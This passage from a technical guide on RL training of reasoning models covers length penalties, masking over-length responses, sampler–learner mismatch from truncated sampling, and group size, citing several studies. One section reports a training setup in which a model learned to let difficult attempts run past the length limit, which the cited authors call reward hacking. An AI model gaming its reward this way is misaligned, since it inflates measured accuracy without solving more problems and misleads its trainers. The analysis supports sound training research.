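A hard cutoff makes no distinction between a response that finishes with 10 tokens to spare and one that finishes with 10,000. The recipe in *DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance Seed and Tsinghua University, adds a penalty that starts before the limit. With $L$ the length of the response, $L_{\max}$ the limit and $L_c$ the width of the penalty zone, the penalty is

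$$R_{\text{length}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } L \le L_{\max} - L_c \\ \dfrac{(L_{\max} - L_c) - L}{L_c} & \text{if } L_{\max} - L_c < L \le L_{\max} \\ -1 & \text{if } L > L_{\max} \end{cases}$$

DAPO set the limit at 20,480 tokens and the penalty zone at 4,096, so responses of up to 16,384 tokens pay nothing. The penalty adds to a correctness reward of +1 or −1:

| Response | Correctness | Penalty | Total |
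|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, 12,000 tokens | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| Correct, 18,432 tokens | +1 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| Correct, 20,480 tokens | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Wrong, 12,000 tokens | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Unfinished at the limit | −1 | −1 | −2 |

A correct response always scores higher than a wrong one, however long it is. But an unfinished response now scores lower than a wrong answer, so a model near the length limit can get a higher score by guessing than by being cut off.

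When GRPO divides advantages by the group's standard deviation, a small penalty can count as much as a large one. If all eight responses in a group are correct and only one enters the penalty zone, its advantage is −2.65 whether the penalty is 0.01 or 1, because the division cancels out the penalty's size. DAPO avoids this by discarding groups in which every answer is correct. Using the penalty without that filter could heavily punish a response for running 41 tokens into the zone.

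DAPO's experiments started from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model and added one technique at a time. Masking over-length responses raised the AIME 2024 score from 30 to 36 and made training more stable. Loosening the clipping rule then raised the score to 38, and adding the soft penalty raised it to 41. Because of this order, the results don't show what the penalty would have achieved if masking hadn't been added first. The penalty can directly affect an unfinished response only if the update includes that response, so it probably replaced the mask when it was added.

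Other penalties apply at every length. Nohara and colleagues tested one called ALP, which subtracts an amount proportional to the response's length and to the model's success rate on the prompt, so it penalizes length more on easy problems. On AIME 2024, a four-billion-parameter base model trained with the best ALP setting scored 24.7% with about 6,600 tokens per response, compared with 19.5% and over 12,000 tokens without a penalty.

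As responses got longer, the model's most frequent answer to a problem was correct more often, but individual responses also differed from that answer more often. So a team that takes a majority vote over many responses has less reason to penalize length than one that uses a single response.

### Masking at different limits

NVIDIA's AceReason project compared masking with penalizing over-length responses at each stage of training. Liu, Yang and colleagues started each stage after the first from the better model of the stage before, so the comparisons isolate the effect within a stage. Masking clearly helped at 8K, where about 30% of responses exceeded the limit at first. It helped less at 16K and made almost no difference at 24K. At 32K it lowered the scores:

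| Final stage, 32K training limit | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench v5 | LiveCodeBench v6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masked, tested at 32K | 70.2 | 62.3 | 52.0 | 45.1 |
| Penalized, tested at 32K | 71.4 | 63.5 | 53.5 | 48.0 |
| Masked, tested at 64K | 72.4 | 64.5 | 53.5 | 45.7 |
| Penalized, tested at 64K | 73.0 | 64.8 | 54.5 | 48.7 |

The AIME differences are small, and the gap of 1.2 points on AIME 2024 is only slightly larger than the noise from sampling answers. The penalized model did better in all eight comparisons, but the comparisons all come from a single pair of training runs.

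Liu, Yang and colleagues attribute the penalized model's lead to its shorter answers, more of which fit into 32K tokens. That can't be the whole explanation, because doubling the test limit to 64K mostly closes the gap on AIME but leaves it at about three points on LiveCodeBench v6. The developers of DeepCoder, an open coding model, had reported that masking helps a model use longer limits at test time. The masked model did gain more than the penalized one from the move to 64K on three of the four benchmarks, but it never caught up.

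Skywork's comparison covers all three rows of the group-of-eight table. The team trained a seven-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1-Distill model with an 8K-token limit and 16 responses per prompt. They split the reward into the probability that a response finishes and the accuracy of those that do, and training can raise either one.

When over-length responses counted as failures, the model first learned to finish more often. Overall training accuracy rose in the first 100 steps because far fewer responses hit the limit, while accuracy among finished responses dropped sharply. Some of that drop may have occurred because attempts at hard problems that used to hit the limit now finished and entered the average.

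Dropping over-length responses before computing the baseline had the opposite effect. Accuracy among finished responses kept rising, but a growing share of responses hit the limit, and overall accuracy fell. He et al. call this a form of reward hacking. Masking over-length responses but keeping them in the baseline gave results in between, as in the toy calculation.

On AIME 2024 with a 32K limit, all three models reached the same accuracy. The one trained without masking used fewer tokens, and its accuracy and response length grew once the training limit was raised to 16K. Skywork therefore used no masking in its final recipe.

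*Tricks or Traps?* compared limits of 8K, 16K and 20K tokens on eight-billion-parameter Qwen3 models. Masking the responses that hit the limit helped substantially at 8K and much less at 20K, where it also made responses longer.

### Unfinished reasoning and endless repetition

The effect of masking depends on what the over-length responses contain. Some are sound solutions that needed more tokens. Labelling these as failures is a mistake, at least if the deployed model will have a higher limit, and masking avoids that mistake. In other responses, the model is repeating itself and would never finish. These are correctly labelled as failures, and masking them removes the only direct signal against looping.

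*Tricks or Traps?* separated repetitive loops from unfinished reasoning by tracing backward from the point where each response stopped and looking for repeated text. A response counted as a loop if the repetition passed a threshold. Over-length responses were more often repetitive at a 20K limit than at 8K, where more of them were unfinished reasoning. This fits AceReason's results, in which the benefit of masking shrank at every longer limit.

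They also found that when they trained instruction-tuned models without masking, loops made up a growing share of over-length responses. With masking, the share fell and stayed low. They conclude that masking helps a model learn when to stop. But masking can also increase the number of over-length responses that don't loop, which could lower the share without the model looping any less. The number of loops per thousand rollouts would show whether looping itself decreased.

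NVIDIA and Skywork disagree at 8K even though both trained seven-billion-parameter models that had learned to imitate DeepSeek-R1's long solutions, so the contents of over-length responses don't fully explain the disagreement. The difficulty of the training problems may explain some of it. NVIDIA used fairly easy problems at this stage, so many unfinished responses would probably have reached a correct answer. Skywork had added hard problems to its training set, and an unfinished attempt at a hard problem is more likely to be wrong anyway. NVIDIA also doesn't specify whether its masked responses stayed in the baseline, and in Skywork's runs that choice determined whether the over-length share rose or fell.

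### Telling them apart

For programming problems, Li and colleagues mask a random fraction of the responses that hit the limit, excluding any that have already given a wrong answer or that end in a loop. They count a response as ending in a loop if its last 128 tokens are identical to the 128 before them.

Masking every over-length response made performance rise quickly and then drop. The selective rule was more stable and ended with higher performance than masking all over-length responses or none. Masking 30% of the qualifying responses lengthened outputs about as fast as masking all of them, so masking a small fraction may be enough.

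The repetition test takes little compute but misses many loops, because two neighbouring blocks of 128 tokens match exactly only if the length of the loop divides 128. It doesn't catch a model that repeats the same 50-token paragraph forever, or one that repeats a sentence with a new number each time. A more tolerant version compares each of the last 1,000 tokens with the token $p$ places earlier, for every $p$ from 1 to 500, and reports a loop if at least 90% match for some $p$. Long tables can trigger it by mistake, so someone should read a few of the responses it flags.

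No test of the text can tell whether an unfinished solution would have been correct. The direct way to find out is to let a sample of over-length responses continue, with the same weights and sampling settings, up to a much higher limit. Suppose a team does this with 200 responses from an 8K stage, continued to 32K, and later with 200 from a 32K stage, continued to 64K. These figures are invented:

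| What happens to the response | From the 8K stage | From the 32K stage |
|---|---|---|
| It was already looping | 6% | 59% |
| It finishes with a correct answer | 52% | 7% |
| It finishes with a wrong answer | 33% | 13% |
| It neither loops nor finishes | 9% | 21% |

At 8K, counting over-length responses as failures would mislabel about half of them. The team should mask the responses that don't loop and count the looping ones as failures. Keeping the masked responses in the baseline preserves some pressure to finish, which guards against the growth in over-length responses that Skywork saw. At 32K, only 7% of over-length responses would have been correct, so the team should count them all as failures or use a soft penalty.

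The first check generates at most 4.8 million extra tokens, about as many as two training steps with 512 responses averaging 5,000 tokens each. The team can skip this check if the deployed model will also have an 8K limit, because a response that needs more tokens will also fail in deployment.

How over-length responses are scored matters less when few responses reach the limit. In *PAEC* (2026), a study of entropy control, about a tenth of responses exceeded a limit of less than 8K tokens at the start of training. The share fell quickly as the model adapted and then stayed low.

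During training, the team should log overall accuracy, accuracy among finished responses, and the share of responses that hit the limit. If accuracy among finished responses rises while overall accuracy falls, the model is probably letting difficult attempts run past the limit. The team should then put masked responses back into the baseline or count them as failures.

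## Keeping the sampler and the learner consistent

Masking over-length responses can lower a policy's entropy in one run and leave it unchanged in another that differs only in its sampling settings. Top-k, top-p and temperature change how varied the rollouts are, but they can also create sampler mismatch, where the learner trains on data from a distribution other than its own. With top-p 0.95, the sampler in the earlier four-token example never draws "Wait", while a learner that scores tokens against the full vocabulary still gives it a probability of 4%. The update formula doesn't correct for this difference, so some of it affects the weights even when it is unrelated to reward.

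Inference and training software also give slightly different probabilities to the same token, even with identical weights. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured this difference in *Rethinking Training–Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*. But a team can avoid a mismatch caused by sampling settings.

### The effect of a constant advantage

As in the earlier discussion of temperature, giving every sampled token the same advantage $c$ changes each logit, on average, by

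$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta z_v] = \eta c\,(\mu_v - \pi_v)$$

If the sampler matches the policy, adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the average update for any token. This is why GRPO can subtract a baseline from the rewards. If the sampler and the policy differ, a positive constant pulls the policy toward the sampler and a negative one pushes it away. For example, with top-p 0.95, a positive constant lowers the probability of the token "Wait" even though no rollout contained it.

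The effect on entropy follows from one derivative. Raising the logit $z_v$ slightly changes the policy's entropy $H$ at a rate of $-u_v$, where $u_v = \pi_v(\ln \pi_v + H)$. Multiplying by the expected logit changes and adding them up gives, for small steps,

$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta H] \approx -\eta c\,\delta, \qquad \delta = \sum_v (\mu_v - \pi_v)\,u_v$$

Wang and colleagues call $\delta$ the *sharpness gap*. The factor $u_v$ is positive for tokens more probable than $e^{-H}$ and negative for the rest. In the four-token example that threshold is 36%, so only "So" has a positive value. With $\eta = 0.5$ as before, the formula gives:

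| Sampler | Sharpness gap | Entropy change, c = +1 | Entropy change, c = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| T = 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| T = 1, top-p 0.95 | +0.010 | −0.005 | +0.005 |
| T = 0.6 | +0.069 | −0.035 | +0.035 |
| T = 1.4 | −0.039 | +0.020 | −0.020 |

The signs in this table hold in general. Wang and colleagues call a sampler *sharper* than the policy if the ratio $\mu_v/\pi_v$ never falls as a token's probability rises, and *flatter* if the ratio never rises. Top-k, top-p, min-p and temperatures below 1 are sharper, while temperatures above 1 are flatter. Under their *sign law*, the gap is positive for every sharper sampler and negative for every flatter one, unless the policy is uniform or the sampler matches it. With a sharper sampler, a positive constant therefore lowers entropy and a negative constant raises it. A flatter sampler reverses both effects.

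For truncation to a set $S$, the proof rewrites the gap as the removed probability times a difference of averages:

$$\delta = (1 - \pi(S))\,(\bar u_{\text{kept}} - \bar u_{\text{removed}})$$

In the example this is 0.04 × (0.154 + 0.088), or about 0.010. The kept tokens always have a higher average $u$ than the removed ones. If the kept tokens include every token with a positive $u$, the removed tokens all have negative $u$, while the kept tokens average above zero. If the kept tokens all have positive $u$, each removed token has a lower $u$, either because its $u$ is negative or because it is less probable and positive values of $u$ rise with probability. A temperature below 1 is equivalent to a mixture of truncations of different sizes, so its gap is positive too. A temperature above 1 followed by truncation fits neither definition, and its effect depends on the policy.

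### How response length creates a constant

A group's advantages sum to zero over its responses but, as noted earlier, not necessarily over its tokens. Take a group with four correct responses and two wrong ones, all 1,000 tokens long, and two more that hit the limit at 4,000 tokens. Suppose every token in the group has equal weight in the loss:

| Treatment of the two over-length responses | Correct | Wrong | Over-length | Average advantage per token |
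|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | +0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.21 |
| Mask, but keep in the baseline | +0.5 | −0.5 | none | +0.17 |
| Drop before computing the baseline | +0.33 | −0.67 | none | 0 |

Wang and colleagues call this average the *net advantage*. With $L_i$ for the length of response $i$, and the ordinary group mean as the baseline,

$$N = \frac{\sum_i L_i A_i}{\sum_i L_i} = \frac{\text{Cov}(r, L)}{\bar L}$$

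Wrong and unfinished responses tend to be longer, so $N$ is usually negative when over-length responses count as failures. Masking removes many tokens with negative advantages. The masked responses still count as zeros in the baseline, which raises the advantages of the other responses, as in the earlier group of eight. In the last row, $N$ is exactly zero only because the six remaining responses are equally long.

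The original GRPO divides by response length, which gives every response the same total weight and so makes this constant zero when failures count. In Dr. GRPO and other losses without that division, the constant is not zero. In short runs with truncated sampling, restoring the division reduced the rise in entropy from about 0.012 nats per step to 0.002. It made little difference to runs with masking, where the advantages don't sum to zero.

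Even when the net advantage is zero, a smaller effect remains because the sharpness gap varies between positions. The gap is close to zero where the next token is nearly certain and larger where the policy is unsure. On a nine-billion-parameter model, Wang and colleagues measured an average gap of 0.0055 per token in wrong responses and 0.0040 in correct ones. Negative advantages therefore fall more often on positions with large gaps, which raises entropy under truncation. Wang and colleagues call this effect and that of the net advantage, taken together, the *mismatch drift*. When over-length responses counted as failures, the net advantage accounted for 66–78% of the drift in this model's batches.

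### Short runs with different samplers

Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-2B on mathematics with 16 groups of eight responses per step and a limit of 2,048 tokens per response. About 30% of responses hit the limit, and another 7% ended without a gradable answer. One version of the training masked both kinds of response, and another counted both as failures. A third also counted them as failures but used a *length-weighted baseline*, which averages reward over tokens instead of responses and makes the net advantage zero.

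The learner always worked at T = 1. The table gives the average change in entropy, in thousandths of a nat per step, over runs of 10 to 15 steps with two or three seeds:

| Sampler | Learner's candidates | Masked | Failures, length-weighted baseline | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k 20, then top-p 0.95 | full vocabulary | −9.4 | +2.4 | +11.9 |
| Top-k 20, then top-p 0.95 | truncated set | +0.1 | −0.3 | −0.7 |
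| No truncation, T = 1 | full vocabulary | −0.4 | −1.0 | −1.1 |
| No truncation, T = 0.7 | full vocabulary | −13.5 | +4.3 | +20.3 |
| No truncation, T = 1.2 | full vocabulary | +21.5 | −6.6 | −11.6 |

With truncated sampling and an uncorrected learner, masking lowered entropy and counting failures raised it. Both effects disappeared when the learner used the truncated set, so truncation alone wasn't responsible. The comparison included only one flatter sampler, T = 1.2, where masking raised entropy and counting failures lowered it in all three seeds. This reversal is strong evidence for the theory, because if masking itself were the cause, entropy would move in the same direction at every temperature.

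Masking and failing also differ in which tokens enter the update, so Wang and colleagues varied only the constant. They counted failures in every run, and each run added a different multiple of each group's net advantage to all of that group's advantages. With truncation, entropy changed by about 0.107 nats per step for each unit of net advantage. The relationship was nearly linear and in the predicted direction. Without truncation, the slope was indistinguishable from zero.

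Milder truncation also mattered. With top-p 0.99 alone, the difference between training with and without masking was 28% as large as with top-k 20 and top-p 0.95 combined. A setting that removes only 1% of the probability isn't necessarily harmless.

The effect had the predicted sign on OLMo-3-7B-Instruct but was much smaller. Masking and failing differed by about 0.003 nats per step, compared with 0.021 on Qwen3.5-2B. The two models had similar sharpness gaps and similar predicted drifts, so the theory predicts the direction of the entropy change but not its size in a particular network.

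### How the drift grows over a longer run

Over more training steps, the same truncated settings led to the entropy collapse and explosion described earlier. When failures counted, entropy exceeded 0.5 nats by step 17 in all three seeds. Held-out accuracy fell from about 46% to 28% at step 25 and to zero at step 50.

The rise accelerates because the sampler's truncation depends on the policy. Each push away from the sampler gives more probability to tokens that top-k discards. The sampler then differs more from the policy, which makes the next push stronger. Wang and colleagues solve this exactly for a simplified position with $k$ equally likely tokens and a large number of equally unlikely ones. With $x$ for the discarded probability and $\kappa$ a constant set by the number of tokens of each kind,

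$$\frac{dx}{dt} = -\eta c \kappa\, x^2(1-x)$$

When $c$ is negative, $x$ grows, and while $x$ is small, its growth rate roughly quadruples each time it doubles. When $c$ is positive, $x$ shrinks more and more slowly. This fits the sudden explosion in entropy without masking and the slow, harmless-looking fall with it.

Top-p discards at most $1-p$ of the probability, whereas top-k sets no such limit. With the length-weighted baseline and top-p 0.95 alone, entropy peaked at 1.4 and 1.7 nats in two runs and then fell. Adding top-k 20 raised entropy to between 4.5 and 7.3 nats. The limit may explain why entropy rose less with top-p alone, but it doesn't explain why entropy later fell.

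The length-weighted baseline delayed the entropy explosion by only 17 or 18 steps, so a 15-step test can make a partial fix look complete. Accuracy reached 56% at step 25 but fell to 23% by step 50, because the gap was associated with wrong answers and so kept pushing entropy up. With the same baseline and no truncation, entropy stayed stable and accuracy reached 68–71% by step 100.

Wang and colleagues tested whether high entropy alone causes entropy to keep rising by dividing the starting model's logits by 1.2, which raised its entropy from 0.30 to 0.40 nats. Entropy then exploded sooner than before under truncated sampling, but returned to about 0.30 nats without truncation.

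The evidence on accuracy at a larger scale comes from a nine-billion-parameter reasoning model that the team trained for ten more steps, with four seeds for each setting. All versions counted over-length responses as failures, added a penalty near the length limit, and used truncated sampling in the test:

| Training sampler | Learner and baseline | Held-out accuracy | Change in entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
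| Top-k 20, then top-p 0.95 | full vocabulary, group mean | 75.3% | +0.215 |
| Top-k 20, then top-p 0.95 | full vocabulary, length-weighted | 83.5% | +0.016 |
| Top-k 20, then top-p 0.95 | truncated set, group mean | 84.2% | +0.035 |
| No truncation | full vocabulary, group mean | 84.0% | +0.007 |

Accuracy was 8.8 points higher with the corrected learner than with the uncorrected one before rounding, with a 95% interval from 2.6 to 15.1. The model's accuracy before these steps was 78.7%, so the difference combines a decline in the uncorrected run with an improvement in the corrected one. Some of that improvement may be recovery from earlier damage, since all versions started from a checkpoint that had already trained for 20 steps with the uncorrected method. The experiment shows that the mismatch can quickly damage a model, but we shouldn't expect a run that was consistent from the start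 to gain nine points in ten steps.

### Removing truncation or repeating it in the learner

The simplest remedy is to sample at T = 1 with no truncation. But many tokens in the vocabulary make no sense at a given position, and without truncation any of them can be sampled. Even if their combined probability is only one in 10,000 at each position, a 10,000-token response will contain one of them on average. When such a response gets a positive advantage, training reinforces the stray token along with the rest of the response.

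DeepSeek gives this reason for truncating in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), its report on a later model. To keep the learner consistent with the sampler, it reuses the sampler's recorded candidate sets in training, as in the earlier NorthCUA example. DeepSeek calls this *Keep Sampling Mask*; a more general name is *sampling-mask replay*. DeepSeek found that combining top-p with the replayed sets kept the model from mixing languages during training, but the report gives no figures comparing runs with and without it.

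Replay works because the learner's probabilities then equal the sampler's, and the update becomes

$$\Delta z_v = \eta A\,(\mathbb{1}[v=y] - \mu_v)$$

for kept tokens and zero for the others. Averaged over the sampler, a constant advantage now has no effect. In the example, "Wait" no longer loses probability through drift. It still can't gain from reward, so replay fixes the mismatch without restoring the exploration that truncation removed.

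Replay needs extra storage for the set of candidate tokens at each position. With top-k 20 and four bytes per token ID, a 10,000-token response needs up to 0.8 megabytes, and a batch of 512 such responses needs up to about 410 megabytes. Top-p alone can keep far more than 20 candidates when the model spreads probability over many tokens, which makes the sets harder to store.

A learner can avoid this by recomputing the set from its own logits. The NVIDIA NeMo-RL documentation page *nemo rl.algorithms.logits sampling utils* describes code that filters the learner's logits by top-k and top-p. Filtering can exhaust GPU memory with a vocabulary of 152,000 tokens, so the code processes the positions in chunks. Wang and colleagues also recomputed the sets in their experiments, and added back the sampled tokens, about 0.06% of the total, that fell outside them because of numerical differences.

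In *Taming the Tail*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) truncate in both the sampler and the learner to exclude the tokens whose probabilities differ most between the inference and training software. Their min-p threshold is about 2.3 millionths of the top token's probability. They report that Qwen3-14B-Base, trained on mathematics with this method and a form of importance weighting, scored 26.55% higher in relative terms than the best score of the uncorrected run. They also prove that truncation changes the expected reward by at most the maximum reward times the number of tokens times the largest probability removed at any position. That bound is loose for long responses. With 16,384 tokens and 0.001% removed at the worst position, it allows a change of 0.16 on a reward between 0 and 1.

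### Importance weights and truncation

Many trainers correct for differences between the sampler and the learner with an *importance weight*, the learner's probability of a token divided by the sampler's. A token that the sampler draws more often than the learner would then counts for less. This works when the sampler can draw every token that the learner can, which is true at any temperature above zero.

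Truncation breaks that condition. For a kept token, the weight is

$$\frac{\pi_v}{\mu_v} = \frac{\pi_v}{\pi_v/\pi(S)} = \pi(S)$$

which is the same for every kept token. In the example, "So", "Then" and "But" all get a weight of 0.96. That makes the whole update 4% smaller but leaves its direction unchanged. The missing tokens would have to come from "Wait", which has no samples to reweight.

In experiments by Wang and colleagues, the kept tokens had an average combined probability of 0.99. Importance weights left 98% of the difference between masking and not masking, and the same weights inside PPO's clipped objective left 103%. Making four clipped updates on each batch, a common way to reuse rollouts, amplified the difference about sevenfold per batch. Without truncation, only about 1% of this amplified difference remained.

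They also cite three runs by contributors to Hugging Face's TRL library. After 300 steps, entropy was 3.63 nats with truncated sampling and importance weights, 0.69 without top-p truncation, and 0.54 with the same truncation applied in the learner. One run per setting is weak evidence on its own, but the results match the pattern expected from the theory.

vLLM, a widely used program for generating rollouts, can hide the problem because by default it returns each token's probability before temperature and truncation are applied. A trainer that uses this probability computes a weight close to 1 and reports no mismatch. To get the probability the sampler used, the trainer has to request vLLM's processed log-probabilities.

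Even for a temperature mismatch, importance weights remove the drift only if the trainer uses them in full. A rare token can have a very large weight, so trainers usually cap or clip the weights. Han and Hu (2026), in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, show that after this change, adding a constant to every reward can again change the average update. Subtracting the group's mean reward solves this if the whole response has one weight, but generally not if each token has its own. Whole-response weights are hard to use because small differences between the learner and the sampler compound. If the learner gives each of 10,000 tokens a probability just 0.1% higher than the sampler does, the response's weight is about 22,000.

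### Score centering

Marek and Ryabinin (2026), in *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, remove the drift by subtraction. The *score* $s_v$ is the gradient of the learner's log-probability for token $v$. When the sampler matches the learner, the average score is zero at every position. When it doesn't, their method subtracts the average that the sampler would produce:

$$\tilde s_y = s_y - \sum_v \mu_v s_v$$

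The learner multiplies this centered score by the advantage as usual. A constant advantage now has no average effect at any position, whatever the source of the mismatch. For a truncated sampler, the method gives exactly the same update as dividing by the kept probability. It also works for a sampler with rounded weights, where the two distributions contain the same tokens but assign them different probabilities.

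The group baseline can't prevent this drift because it balances whole responses, while the drift arises at individual positions. After a correct first half of a solution, the average advantage is positive, so the policy moves toward the sampler there. After a mistake, the average is negative and the policy moves away. The sampler then receives the updated weights, which carry the error forward. Marek and Ryabinin argue that imitation learning tolerates text from a completely different model because its target stays fixed, while reinforcement learning can fail over small differences because its target moves with the learner.

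Exact centering needs the sampler's probability for every token in the vocabulary. Storing these probabilities for 1,024 responses of 32,000 tokens each would take about 20 terabytes, so the method records only those of the 128 most likely tokens. It fills in the rest from the learner's distribution, rescaled so that all the probabilities sum to one. With top-k 20, this approximation is unnecessary because the sampler gives every token outside the top 20 a probability of zero.

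Marek and Ryabinin tested the method on a 30-billion-parameter model whose sampler used progressively coarser number formats. With 8-bit floating-point weights, even the uncorrected run was stable. When they also reduced the sampler's stored context to four bits, the uncorrected run collapsed within 200 steps, while score centering and capped importance weights reached training accuracies of 52% and 51%. In a still coarser format, score centering reached 30%, capped weights reached 12%, and everything else reached less than 5%. They chose severe settings to produce failures in short runs. The results suggest that ordinary differences in precision need no correction over a few hundred steps, but they don't show whether smaller errors build up over thousands.

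Score centering worked less well when the sampler received new weights only every 64 steps, and combining it with capped importance weights gave the best results in that setting. Centering removes the drift, but it still credits each token based on how the response turned out when the old sampler finished it. The current learner might continue differently after the same token and get a better or worse result.

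*Regularized Score Centering* (Bai, Ye and colleagues, 2026) adds a penalty that keeps the learner's next-token distribution close to the sampler's. The penalty mattered much more in agent tasks, where one action can make later ones possible or impossible, than in mathematics. On Crafter, a survival game, the regularized method with capped weights scored 52% above the best baseline that didn't use centering. With a dense model on mathematics, adding the penalty to centering changed accuracy by less than one point.

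Some of the method's headline gains are less impressive in absolute terms. On BabyAI, a set of navigation tasks, it scored 9.9 times as high as the best baseline, but that baseline solved only 1.8% of tasks. On AppWorld, where agents operate simulated applications, the 14.3% improvement was a rise from 12.3% to 14.0%, about as large as the variation between seeds. On the shopping benchmark WebShop, the method tied with a baseline that used importance weights and clipping.

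Marek and Ryabinin found the 128-token approximation as good as exact centering, but Bai and colleagues got better final scores in every comparison when they instead estimated the average from extra tokens drawn from the sampler, which doesn't require generating more responses. The mathematics comparisons had one seed each, so the advantage is uncertain there. The penalty becomes infinite if the sampler gives zero probability to a token that the learner allows, so a team using top-k or top-p would have to apply the truncation in the learner first.

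### What training software does by default

The code survey by Wang and colleagues also covered truncation. Thirteen of the 19 trainers sample at T = 1 without truncation unless the user changes something, so their defaults are consistent. The trainers differ more in what happens once a user turns on top-k or top-p:

| Response to truncated sampling | Trainers |
|---|---|
| Corrects the learner automatically, at least for some settings | TRL's asynchronous trainer, NeMo-RL, slime, prime-rl |
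| Offers a correction that is off by default | verl, Unsloth, SkyRL |
| Refuses to run | torchtitan |
| Has no correction | TRL's standard GRPO trainer, OpenRLHF, open-instruct, Megatron-LM, ROLL, AReaL, torchforge, tinker-cookbook, ART, Atropos, rLLM |

Automatic corrections may be incomplete. The one in slime covers top-p but not top-k, and the one in NeMo-RL doesn't cover min-p. ROLL had the riskiest defaults. It sampled at temperature 0.95 with top-p 0.7 and top-k 50 and didn't correct for the truncation, and its learner doesn't divide the logits by the temperature.

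A user can also get truncation without setting it. Megatron-LM's client doesn't specify a top-k, so the server uses the value from the model's configuration file, which is 20 for Qwen3. Wang and colleagues inferred this from the code and didn't run it. Several frameworks added their corrections only during 2026, so older versions may behave differently.

They also classified 105 published reports and recipes. Fifty didn't disclose the sampler. Of the other 55, 46 used no truncation and a matching temperature, two corrected for truncation, and seven (13%) trained with an uncorrected mismatch. Most reports on large models didn't disclose the sampler, so the 13% rate describes public recipes better than it does commercial training.

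### Sampling colder on purpose

A mismatch can be useful if the learner corrects for it. The earlier experiments with outdated samplers used a method Pan calls *decoupled cooling*. The sampler draws at T = 0.8 while the learner stays at T = 1, and an importance weight, capped at 2, corrects for the difference.

In the four-token example, lowering the temperature to 0.8 raises the share of "So" from 60% to 67.2% and lowers that of "Wait" from 4% to 2.3%. The weights are 0.89 for "So" and 1.76 for "Wait", so "Wait" is sampled less often but counts for more each time, and the two effects cancel on average. The correction is inexact when a token is much rarer than "Wait", because it would need a weight above the cap of 2.

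Cooling keeps an outdated sampler close to the learner because it produces more of the likely tokens, and the two models' probabilities for those tokens drift apart more slowly. After 110 updates without new sampler weights on the 1.5-billion-parameter model, Pan measured a divergence between the two distributions of 0.05 to 0.06 nats per token with cooling and 0.12 to 0.13 without it. The uncooled runs passed 1 nat between steps 171 and 181 and collapsed by step 190, just before the new weights were due at step 192. Their accuracy on test problems had looked normal for the first 150 steps.

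Lowering the learning rate also keeps the two distributions closer, but it slows learning. These final accuracies are averages over two seeds, with 300 updates in every run:

| Sampling temperature | Updates between new sampler weights | Learning rate | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 96 | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 85.7% |
| 0.8 | 96 | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 86.1% |
| 1.0 | 192 | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 60.5% |
| 0.8 | 192 | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 85.7% |
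| 1.0 | 192 | 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 82.4% |
| 1.0 | 192 | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 78.9% |

On a seven-billion-parameter model, Pan found that when the sampler kept its old weights, uncooled training failed after about 120 updates and cooled training after about 180. Refreshing the sampler every 144 updates should therefore let cooled training, but not uncooled training, get through the first interval, and this happened on both seeds. The uncooled runs degraded before the first refresh and ended at 68% and 81%, while the cooled runs ended at 92% and 93%. One cooled run also degraded for a while during its second interval, so getting through one interval doesn't guarantee getting through the next.

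Lowering the sampling temperature delays the failure but doesn't prevent it. When the sampler received new weights only once every 288 updates, training became unstable at every temperature from 0.6 to 1.0. On harder mathematics with a doubled learning rate, runs at lower temperatures declined later and more gradually, but still fell from a peak of 70% to about 40%. The experiments cover only one model family and two mathematical datasets. They also kept the sampler frozen for long periods, whereas in a production system each batch usually mixes responses of different ages.

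The importance weights are essential. Without them, three cooled runs reached 81–85% and then fell to 3%, 29% and 35%, even though the sampler received new model weights every 96 updates. vLLM's default probabilities would cause a similar error because they leave out the temperature, which makes the importance weights wrong.

### Finding a mismatch in a new run

Suppose a team trains a reasoning model at T = 1 without setting top-k or top-p, and counts over-length responses as failures. Entropy rises from 0.31 to 0.48 nats in 15 steps, and reward starts to fall. The team first prints the settings the inference software used and finds top-k 20 and top-p 0.95, which the software took from the model's configuration file.

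It then takes a batch sampled with the current weights and compares each token's processed log-probability with the learner's. In a consistent run, the average difference is close to zero. Here the sampler's log-probabilities are higher by 0.01 nats on average, which corresponds to keeping about 99% of the probability. The net advantage is −0.08. With a sharper sampler, a negative constant should raise entropy, which is consistent with the direction of the observed change.

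To confirm the cause, the team restarts from the first checkpoint and repeats the 15 steps with two changes, one at a time. These figures are invented:

| Version | Entropy after 15 steps |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.48 |
| No truncation | 0.30 |
| Truncated, with the sampler's token set replayed | 0.31 |

Either change solves the problem. The team should choose sampling without truncation unless the responses then contain stray tokens or switch languages, in which case replay is worth the storage. If entropy had risen in all three versions, the cause would be something else, perhaps a temperature too high for the task.

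Lowering the sampling temperature to counter rising entropy makes the sampler even sharper relative to the learner if the learner doesn't divide its logits by the new temperature. With a negative net advantage, entropy would then rise even faster.

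## Choosing how many responses to sample per prompt

A team whose sampler and learner agree still has to choose the group size G. A larger group costs more, since generating responses is usually the slowest part of a run. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, write the total number of responses as

$$C = B \cdot G \cdot M$$

with $B$ the number of prompts per step and $M$ the number of steps. Doubling the group therefore doubles the cost, unless the team halves the number of prompts or steps. In return, the team gets a less noisy baseline and fewer uninformative groups.

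### A less noisy baseline

The group's mean reward is an estimate of the model's success rate $p$ on that prompt, with a standard error of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/G}$. If the model solves a problem half the time, the standard error is 0.18 with 8 responses, 0.09 with 32 and 0.03 with 256. A group of eight on that problem will contain six or more correct responses 14% of the time. With six correct, the baseline is 0.75, so each correct response gets an advantage of +0.25 instead of +0.5.

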